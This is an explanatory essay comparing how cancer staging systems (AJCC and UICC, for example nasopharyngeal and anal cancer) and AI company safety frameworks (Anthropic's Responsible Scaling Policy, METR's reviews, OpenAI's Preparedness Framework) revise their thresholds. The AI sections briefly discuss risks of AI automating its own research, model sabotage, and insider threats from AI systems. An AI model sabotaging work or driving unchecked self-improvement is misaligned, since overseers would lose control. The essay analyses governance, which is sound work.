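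Adding factors to a staging system can create categories whose risks no one has measured directly. *Characterizing population-wide genomic risk distribution* adds a gene-based score called Decipher, in ten levels, to STAR-CAP's nine groups, which gives 90 combinations. The researchers estimated the risk for each combination by multiplying the STAR-CAP group's risk by the effect of Decipher in earlier trials, rather than by following patients in each one. In those trials, each step up the Decipher scale raised the risk of death from prostate cancer by 23% in one set of men and 45% in another. Over the nine steps from the bottom level to the top, that compounds to about six times the risk using the first figure and 28 times using the second.

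## Nasopharyngeal cancer: revision under rolling updates

The eighth edition was the last manual that the AJCC published as a whole. Since 2021, the AJCC has released staging rules one cancer at a time, under the name Version 9. It revised its rules for cancer of the nasopharynx, the upper part of the throat behind the nose, in this way.

### One cancer at a time

Baker and Washington (2021), two pathologists on AJCC committees, explained the move to rolling updates soon after the first release, which covered cervical cancer. The AJCC had published its printed manual every six or seven years, and it wanted rules that stayed current and met the needs of doctors and registries as they arose. Digital publication would also let hospitals load new rules directly into their software.

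The AJCC also promised stricter standards of evidence. Asare (2024), who chairs the editorial committee, writes in *American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) Version 9 Staging Protocols* that a dedicated team now reviews the data behind proposed changes. Asare adds that the deadlines of registries and software suppliers determine when releases come out. New rules take effect on the 1 January after their release, so in practice the "rolling" updates come in yearly batches.

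| Year in effect | Cancers moving to Version 9 |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Cervix |
| 2022 | None |
| 2023 | Anus, appendix, brain and spinal cord |
| 2024 | Vulva, six neuroendocrine tumours of the digestive system |
| 2025 | Lung, thymus, mesothelioma, nasopharynx |
| 2026 | Salivary glands, HPV-associated throat cancer |
| 2027 | Breast, colon, rectum, three cancers of the eye area |

In the AJCC's 2026 list, 17 of about 75 disease chapters are on Version 9. Prostate, thyroid and pancreatic cancer are among those still on the eighth edition. The source for the 2027 batch is the American College of Surgeons' *Cancer Programs News* (2026).

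Asare expected about five releases a year, but the average so far is about three. Even at five a year, the last chapters would not come out until the late 2030s, some twenty years after the eighth edition took effect. Delay does little harm when a cancer's staging rules still work, and the old manuals often carried chapters over unchanged. But with each new manual, every panel had a deadline for reviewing its rules. Under rolling release, someone has to set that deadline for each cancer.

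### The UICC still publishes a book

In May 2025 the UICC said that its committee had discussed sharing updates more flexibly, but that publishing formats did not yet support rolling updates. The committee met again a year later, with the AJCC taking part. UICC (2026) reports that the meeting discussed future updates, but does not mention a decision to release them one at a time.

The two bodies can therefore agree on a rule and still apply it in different years. The nasopharyngeal revision was expected to launch worldwide in January 2025. The AJCC kept to that date, while the UICC recommended using its new book from January 2026.

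Sometimes the UICC updates its rules before the AJCC does. The man in the colorectal example, whose ragged nodule has a fragment of vein at its edge, is stage III in Britain in 2026 because British pathologists use the UICC's ninth edition. In the United States he is stage II until the AJCC replaces its eighth-edition rules in January 2027. *From Anatomical Staging to Precision Prognostication* describes a similar difference in gallbladder cancer, where the UICC's ninth edition split the earliest tumours between stages IA and IB while the AJCC stayed with the eighth.

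The UICC can publish changes between books. It posts corrections online, most recently in July 2026. In 2021 it also revised its cervical rules and let hospitals use them early, provided they labelled the result "Cervix Uteri TNM 2021". A dated label like this would work for any cancer and would be clearer than the present names, because "ninth edition" means a whole UICC book and "Version 9" means whichever AJCC chapters have changed. The Royal College of Pathologists tells British pathologists always to name both the staging body and the edition, and to report both stages if they adopt a new edition early.

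### How the nasopharyngeal rules changed

About 83% of new nasopharyngeal cancers occur in Asia, and doctors treat most patients with radiotherapy, usually combined with chemotherapy. Treatment had improved so much that the old stages were becoming misleading. Pan, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Ninth Version of the AJCC and UICC Nasopharyngeal Cancer TNM Staging Classification*, found that 82% of patients in eighth-edition stage IVA were alive after five years, and that survival hardly differed between stage I (96.7%) and stage II (95.6%).

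The working group consisted of investigators from mainland China and Hong Kong, and representatives of the AJCC and UICC staging committees. It worked in five steps.

1. It published a systematic review of the anatomical and other factors that predict survival.
2. It tested the published suggestions on 4,914 patients treated at eight centres in 2014 and 2015. Of these, 4,701 had no distant spread and 213 did.
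3. It invited Jun Ma to validate the findings on other patients, and considered only changes that both studies supported.
4. An AJCC and UICC panel of cancer specialists, radiologists and pathologists judged whether each change was sound, relevant to treatment and usable in clinics.
5. The AJCC's evidence committee reviewed the result.

The third step was a useful check, although Ma also co-authored the main paper. The validation study had 2,990 patients, according to *Results of applying the 9th edition TNM classification in the staging assessment* (Nguyen Van, Nguyen Huy and colleagues, 2026).

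The check stopped two proposed changes to T, so the panel left it as it was. In the main study, patients whose tumours had reached certain chewing muscles died at 2.5 times the rate of others in T2, which suggested moving them to T3, but Ma's data showed no such difference. Ma's study supported moving early invasion of the skull base from T3 down to T2, but the main study did not.

The panel unanimously changed the N category so that cancer that has spread from a lymph node into neighbouring muscle, skin, nerves or blood vessels now counts as N3, the highest level. After adjustment for other factors, these patients had a death rate 1.67 times that of other patients with affected nodes. Smaller breaches, into fat or between nodes, made no significant difference. The group limited the rule to unequivocal cases because readers of scans disagree about the rest. That was sensible, but the group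 did not measure how often its own radiologists agreed, which can matter a lot, as it did with the bowel cancer deposits.

The group also divided distant spread into M1a, for up to three metastases, and M1b, for more. Five-year survival was 60.7% for M1a and 44.2% for M1b. Ma's study suggested counting liver involvement too, but only 35 of the 213 patients had both few metastases and an affected liver, so the panel kept the simpler rule.

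The largest change was to the stage groups.

| Extent of disease | 8th edition | Version 9 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 N0 | I | IA |
| T2 N0 | II | IA |
| T1–2 N1 | II | IB |
| T1–2 N2, or T3 N0–2 | III | II |
| T4 or N3, no distant spread | IVA | III |
| Up to three metastases | IVB | IVA |
| More than three metastases | IVB | IVB |

The split between IA and IB is based more on treatment than on survival, which was 97.2% in IA and 95.5% in IB. Only 16% of N1 patients had radiotherapy alone, compared with 64% of N0 patients. After the researchers adjusted for chemotherapy, N1 patients died at 2.84 times the N0 rate (plausible range 1.05 to 7.71). Merging the two groups might have encouraged doctors to withhold chemotherapy from patients who were doing well because of it.

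Version 9 did separate patients better. Five-year survival was 96.0% in the new stage I and 93.1% in the new stage II, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers also ranked the two systems on a set of measures that included the concordance index, and Version 9 ranked higher in 92% of 5,000 random resamples of their patients. That percentage shows how consistently Version 9 ranked higher, but not by how much. All the patients came from regions where the disease is common, and 97.5% had the same type of tumour. The researchers accept that Version 9 still needs testing on the rarer type that the Epstein-Barr virus does not cause.

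Nguyen Van and colleagues restaged 555 patients treated at Vietnam's national cancer hospital in 2025. The new rules changed the stage of 490 (88.3%). Most of these changes were renumbering, since 353 patients moved from stage III to II or from IVA to III. Treatment changed for one patient, whose N category rose from N1 to N3.

That is partly because doctors still had to use international guidelines written for the eighth edition. In those guidelines, the advice for "stage III" is meant for T3 or N2 disease, but a patient who is stage III under Version 9 has T4 or N3 disease. Until the guidelines are updated, doctors need to look up advice by T and N category rather than by stage number.

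### Why a blood test stayed out of the stages

Most nasopharyngeal cancers carry the common Epstein-Barr virus. The tumour sheds viral DNA into plasma, the liquid part of blood, so the amount there roughly reflects how much tumour there is. The review *Epstein–Barr virus based biomarkers and targeted therapies in nasopharyngeal carcinoma* describes models that combine this measurement with stage and separate patients by risk better than either does alone.

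The working group considered the test but left it out because, according to Pan and colleagues, many places do not have it, laboratories measure the DNA differently and so propose very different cutoffs, and some patients with advanced disease have no detectable viral DNA.

The second reason is well supported. *Selection and Validation of Induction Chemotherapy Beneficiaries* lists cutoffs of 500, 1,500 and 4,000 copies per millilitre at different centres. In *Performance of the cobas EBV and cobas BKV assays*, five European laboratories measured diluted samples of a World Health Organization reference standard, and their own tests were off by as much as 0.914 log10, or about eightfold. If a patient's true level were 1,000 units and the cutoff were 4,000, an accurate laboratory would put the patient well below the cutoff, while the least accurate one would report about 8,200, well above it.

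A commercial test that all five laboratories also ran stayed within 0.112 of the expected value, or about 23%. So the problem can be solved, but not by shared instructions alone. In *An international collaboration to harmonize the quantitative plasma*, four centres tested samples from the same 40 patients using one protocol but their own calibrators, the reference samples used to convert a machine's signal into a number. A further round used common calibrators and reagents.

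Farrag, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Prognostic Relevance of Pre-Treatment Epstein–Barr Virus Levels*, warn that results from plasma and whole blood are not interchangeable, because whole blood also contains infected white cells. They found that virus levels before treatment did not predict survival in about 100 children and young people from regions where the disease is rare. The study was small enough to have missed a moderate effect, but the result is still a reason to check the marker in each population before putting it into a worldwide rule.

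Leaving the test out was the right decision for now, because a patient's stage could otherwise have depended on which hospital ran it. Hospitals can still record the level beside the stage, along with the test used and the type of sample. The working group plans to consider next whether it can add the marker.

### What a new version costs to put into use

Rolling release shortened the wait for some cancers. The new cervical rules came three years after the eighth edition took effect, and a full manual would probably have taken several years longer. The nasopharyngeal revision still took seven years, about as long as the old cycle, because researchers needed patients with five years of follow-up. Publishing chapters separately only avoided a further wait for chapters on other cancers, such as breast and prostate.

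Rolling updates create work for cancer registries every year. NAACCR's *2027 Implementation Guidelines and Recommendations* (2026) sets out the work for January 2027 for registries across North America.

- Registries add seven new schemas, the sets of fields and codes for particular cancers. They keep the old ones for patients diagnosed up to the end of 2026.
- The fields that hold the T category grow to 18 characters, because the new breast categories need longer codes.
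- The new rules separate colon from rectal cancer, so registries must also split the existing records, which share one schema.
- Central registries that calculate thyroid stages automatically must correct old results. The software had put tumours of exactly 4 cm in the category above T2.

Some of the detail is lost when cases are recorded. Version 9 for lung cancer distinguishes one affected group of lymph nodes in the middle of the chest from several, and the 2027 standard adds 42 fields for recording individual groups. The Commission on Cancer, which accredits hospital cancer programmes, recommends filling these fields with a default code, partly because there are so many.

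Doctors and pathologists can also end up using different rules. Version 9 for salivary gland and HPV-associated throat cancers took effect on 1 January 2026, but the matching forms for pathologists were not due until March. In *AJCC Version 9 Cancer Staging System*, the American College of Surgeons warned that pathology reports might still use the eighth edition in the meantime and told clinical teams to stage by Version 9 anyway, so for two months or more a patient's file could contain both.

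Hospitals also get less notice. They had fifteen months to prepare for the eighth edition, but the American College of Surgeons planned to release the 2027 protocols in the last quarter of 2026, at most three months before they apply. NAACCR gave software suppliers some of the details in August. The 2027 protocols include breast cancer, yet outsiders still have little time for a trial run like the one that exposed the flaws in the 2016 breast tables. The AJCC could publish updates yearly and still leave more time before they take effect, and it would do well to do this for complicated tables.

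### A rival proposal for anal cancer

The AJCC's Version 9 rules for anal cancer, in effect since 2023, corrected the order of two stages. Under the eighth edition, patients in stage IIIA (small tumours with affected nodes) lived longer than those in stage IIB (larger tumours with clear nodes), so Version 9 swapped the two groups.

*Comparison of the TNM9th and 8th editions for localized and locally advanced anal cancer* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, August 2024) tested the change on 5,384 American patients who had not had surgery and confirmed that it had corrected the order of those two groups. *Comparative evaluation of TNM staging systems (eighth vs. ninth edition)* later found the same. But within stage III, median survival was 102 months for IIIA, 88 for IIIB and 128 for IIIC, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Stages IIIB and IIIC had only 91 and 133 patients.

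Zheng and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that relies more on the tumour. All T1 cancers would be stage I, T2 would be stage II, and T3 and T4 would be stage III. Affected nodes would be used only to subdivide stages II and III. The concordance index was 0.586 for the eighth edition, 0.598 for Version 9 and 0.604 for the proposal.

All three figures are closer to chance than to perfect ranking, and the proposal improves on Version 9 by half as much as Version 9 improved on the eighth edition. The researchers designed the scheme on the same patients they used to test it, which inflates its score. Among patients diagnosed from 2014 to 2018, its lead over Version 9 shrank to 0.002 (0.602 against 0.600).

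Under the old system, such a proposal would have waited for the next manual. The AJCC could now adopt it in any January, which makes it more important to have a rule for when a gain is too small to act on. Pan and colleagues' rule for their own revision is to defer changes of marginal benefit until further studies confirm them. By that rule, the anal cancer proposal should wait, since a gain of 0.006 would not justify another round of new schemas, retraining and restaged records.

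## Anthropic: thresholds that proved hard to judge

The AJCC changes the rules for a given cancer once every several years, even under rolling release. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the final five months. It made several changes because it could not tell whether its models had reached a threshold, and others because readers could not tell what a threshold meant.

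### Nine versions in three years

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how Anthropic gave the levels force by promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

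The table below draws on the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and on the company's policy page.

| Version | In force | Change to thresholds | Reason given | Marked-up copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Sept 2023 | First thresholds | – | – |
| 2.0 | Oct 2024 | Self-replication demoted to a "checkpoint"; AI research threshold added | Self-replication at that level did not call for ASL-3; AI research could outpace testing | None listed |
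| 2.1 | Mar 2025 | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes added; AI research threshold split in two | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | None listed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | None; security standard narrowed | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks in question | Yes |
| 3.0 | Feb 2026 | All rewritten | Thresholds ambiguous; higher levels out of one company's reach | None listed |
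| 3.1 | Apr 2026 | AI research threshold clarified | Readers found two meanings in it | Yes |
| 3.2 | Apr 2026 | None; oversight rules changed | – | Yes |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold reworded | To follow the feared scenario more closely | Yes |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised | To catch the start of self-reinforcing progress | Yes |

Until October 2024, a level such as "ASL-3" could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it. Version 2.0 limited the term to safeguards. Anyone comparing a 2023 document with a 2025 one has to allow for that, much as a reader of older cancer papers has to check whose "fourth edition" is meant. Anthropic also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Instead, it had to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

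Some of the first version's requirements had also been hard to meet. In a review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had lacked basic prompting techniques, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin. Version 2.0 lengthened the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the margin, which Anthropic said the science of testing could not yet support with a precise figure. Relaxing rules it had just broken invites suspicion, though Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself.

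Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose each change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The changelog does not attribute individual changes to anyone. No outside body has to approve a change, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

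Anthropic offers marked-up copies of the later, mostly smaller revisions. But in May 2026 its policy page listed none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which together added, split or replaced most of the thresholds. A line-by-line comparison of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, so a short table matching each old threshold to its replacement, like the one for nasopharyngeal stages, would have been more useful.

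### The zone of ambiguity

The February 2026 rewrite grew out of difficulty judging whether models could help someone make biological weapons. For some time, Anthropic could show that a model was safe by giving it quick tests of biological knowledge, since a model that failed them could hardly help anyone make a weapon. Then the models began to pass most of these tests, so the tests could no longer show that they were safe. But passing did not show that the risk was high either, because a model can know a great deal of biology without being able to get an untrained person through the laboratory work. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

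Doctors face the same problem with scans, so the lung cancer patient's doctors checked her PET-CT result with a needle sample. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a trial in a real laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

In unclear cases Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. It had put ASL-3 protections in place in May 2025 and found the burden of running them reasonable. This is sensible for a company protecting its own product, because a false alarm does only modest harm. But Anthropic had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and "we may have crossed it" persuades few people. In staging terms, the thresholds guided treatment but were a poor way to inform others.

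The threshold for AI research had become just as hard to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, and as a precaution it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a different test. The result for Opus 4.6 therefore applies to a threshold that no longer exists, and nobody can convert it to the new one without assessing the model again.

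### From safety levels to safety arguments

Ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for the rewrite. Another was politics, as governments had moved slowly on AI safety and cared more about competitiveness and growth. The third was that the higher levels might demand things no company could do alone. RAND had judged in a report that protecting a model's files against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it decided this would defeat their purpose.

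Version 3.0 therefore split the policy into one column of measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and another of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. Instead of listing required controls, the recommendations now say that a developer should make a strong argument at each threshold that its models are safe. For the lower weapons threshold, the developer has to show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the model.

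Anthropic says it found a list of specific controls too rigid for models that do not yet exist. An argument can adapt to a model's actual capabilities, and it keeps attention on the danger instead of the checklist. The company concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument. It thinks outside bodies should eventually judge the arguments, but until they do, the developer both makes the argument and decides whether it is strong enough. The name ASL-3 now refers only to safeguards already in use.

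The larger loss was the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still began with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The new policy keeps a firm duty to delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead in building a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the AI research threshold, or when all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match.

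Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but argued that they had misread the earlier versions. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

That is a fair account of the old text, but it only partly answers the objection. A company that wants to escape a revisable promise still has to revise it in public and explain why, which is a deterrent. Since February, Anthropic can pass one of the higher thresholds, fall short of the industry-wide standard and still comply with its own policy, as long as it discloses the gap in one of the Risk Reports it now publishes every three to six months.

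Anthropic's main argument for loosening the promise is that if one careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. The argument is serious, but the company acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen". A staging committee that wanted to change a rule for a similar reason would at least have to show that the old rule had harmed some patients.

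### Moving the threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. The new wording covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the few hundred or so leading specialists in the field.

This made the threshold harder to reach. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic reported in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. A model that may have met the threshold in April did not meet it in June, although the model had not changed, much as the 50-year-old woman's thyroid cancer fell from stage IV to stage I.

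There may be good grounds for the change, since supplying a team with an expert it lacks is more dangerous than saving a skilled team some weeks of reading. But the AJCC could point to how well the patients it moved to lower stages had fared. Anthropic has no such evidence, because nobody can observe the outcomes. The company did come close to double reporting by stating both that its models may help significantly and that they fall short of the new wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on the revised thresholds for weapons and AI research.

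### Doubling the pace of AI research

Anthropic has added or altered the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research in five of the nine versions of its policy. The worry is that AI systems will help build better AI systems, which will help even more, until the other dangerous abilities arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

Under version 3.4, a developer reaches the threshold in either of two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", has several conditions:

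1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
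3. As a result, the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one, and that progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in the computing power behind a model. Two normal years bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, so doubling the rate requires an increase of about 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold.

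The February wording did not make this clear. It described compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one, and readers pointed out that this could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. The two can differ widely. If AI lets every researcher write code twice as fast, but their experiments still wait in a queue for the same number of chips, coding productivity doubles while progress may speed up by only a fraction.

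Version 3.1, in April, settled on progress in capabilities, the harder of the two to reach. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in its changelog it mentioned "some substantive changes" to how it applies the threshold. If careful readers can read a rule in two ways, choosing one reading is a substantive change for anyone who had relied on the other.

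In July the company addressed a further case. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the speed of research, but the overall trend shows no acceleration. Version 3.4 puts this case below the threshold because the trend may simply continue at the same pace if other factors keep slowing progress. The reasoning is sound, given that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway progress, but Anthropic admits that turning that idea into a test has been difficult.

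### METR and the factor of 1.97

In May, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) published a first review of Anthropic's judgements on this threshold, covering the company's February Risk Report. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of how its staff used the model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had come out since, including its own tests.

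The judgment in the August report was closer. Anthropic described the speed-up from AI in the public version as significant but short of a doubling. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before, and according to The Next Web, its clearest tests no longer showed gains. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) noted that the report also covered an unreleased "Model 2" that seemed stronger than the company's best public model.

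METR's researchers could read the unredacted report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what the public could not see. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, which in Anthropic's own example would mean a 76-fold increase in a year instead of 81-fold.

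The gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is as small as the gap between the two prostate patients on either side of the PSA cutpoint. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, and that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by that date. The July revision, which ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, had taken effect a week earlier.

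METR also made its own estimate, using data its staff spent eleven weeks gathering at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

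The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The choice of baseline also matters. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI has therefore multiplied progress by about 1.6 relative to that baseline, which is clearly below 2. This division of credit is rough, but the policy requires a doubling against both baselines, and a company could reach it against only one.

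Disagreement was therefore to be expected. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Cotra summarises the test by comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, the baseline more favourable to that conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

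### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and it described the threshold in its prospectus for investors. Zinner compared three successive versions of the passage:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- By 2 November, it had added that this had already occurred in the past, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
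- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before the last filing. In the system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step up from its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objected to the company's account of this risk under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit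 Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

The two statements are consistent. The system card concerns one model, while the filing concerns the speed of the company's research, which the policy lets the company judge by what it expects as well as what it observes. That rule makes sense because benchmarks can show that progress has sped up only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always strengthen its safeguards too late. A cancer staging committee could not adopt such a rule, because a patient's stage depends on what doctors find, not on how they expect the tumour to progress.

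A forecast is much harder for outsiders to check, however. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions. The filing did not name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration that Anthropic expected from them. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's policy page or in its newsroom, so people had to read a document meant for investors to learn that Anthropic had met one of its most serious thresholds.

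It is also unclear which duties now apply. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, and Anthropic must have an outside expert review any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model. But Anthropic has met the threshold without naming a model that crosses it. Lung cancer staging avoids this difficulty because it assigns a stage to each patient's cancer, not to a hospital. Anthropic's other plans at the threshold include keeping central logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search them for threats from employees or AI systems, and ambitious projects to protect its models from theft. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would report further.

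### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The stated reason was to make sure that safety and security measures keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company would hold back its newest model for six weeks while it strengthened safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

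In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that contained the announcement, Amodei argues for slowing AI development and for laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He calls a halt to development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He presents Anthropic's own measures as voluntary first steps, which fits the policy's statement, in place since April, that Anthropic was free to pause whenever it saw fit.

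Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, partly on the argument that a developer that stops alone may do more harm than good. It has now paused alone, though briefly and only for releases. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, and that the company's shares jumped on the news. A one-day rise in the share price is weak evidence about the cost of a long pause, but this short one evidently did not frighten investors.

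Pausing releases is a reasonable response to the risk that customers will misuse a model for hacking, but it does little to address the threshold that Anthropic had declared met three weeks earlier, because the company's own staff can keep using an unreleased model to speed up their research. Anthropic has not yet revised the threshold or the plans attached to it. On 2 December, its policy page still listed version 3.4 as the newest.

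## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: removing levels and adding them

While Anthropic rewrote what its thresholds mean, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed how many levels they use. OpenAI cut its levels from four to two in April 2025. A year later, Google DeepMind added a new kind of level below its existing ones.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (the ability to operate without people). OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could keep developing it only if it was rated High or lower.

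OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept only two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development too.

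| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
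| AI self-improvement | Matches giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |

OpenAI's baseline for help with weapons is the tools available in 2021, and its baseline for help with research is its own staff in 2024. Fixed dates keep a threshold from drifting upwards as AI tools become ordinary. OpenAI's levels still do not match other companies' levels. Progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate put Anthropic close to its threshold for AI research, but would be far short of the fivefold speed in OpenAI's Critical definition.

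OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in how it ran its safety work. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and makes recommendations, which senior management accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee. No outside body has to agree.

The two lower levels let outsiders see a model becoming more dangerous before any duty applied. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz grants that these levels might look useless, since everyone accepted the release of Medium models. Under the new scheme, a model far below High and one just below it get the same rating.

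OpenAI kept some early warning that a model is nearing a threshold. Its automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached one, and it promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross one. In June 2025, it announced extra precautions because its models were approaching High in biology. But the public now learns that a model is close to a threshold only if OpenAI chooses to announce it, whereas OpenAI would have routinely published a Medium rating.

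Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, prefers the new structure because it better explains how tests and safeguards fit together and covers the risk that a model misbehaves inside the company. It mainly objects that the framework never states how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so commits the company to little. Merging the levels did not cause this weakness, but it made the framework depend more on the two that remain.

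### Which risks to track

The 2025 framework tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the ability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe:** the harm would reach the scale described above.
4. **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
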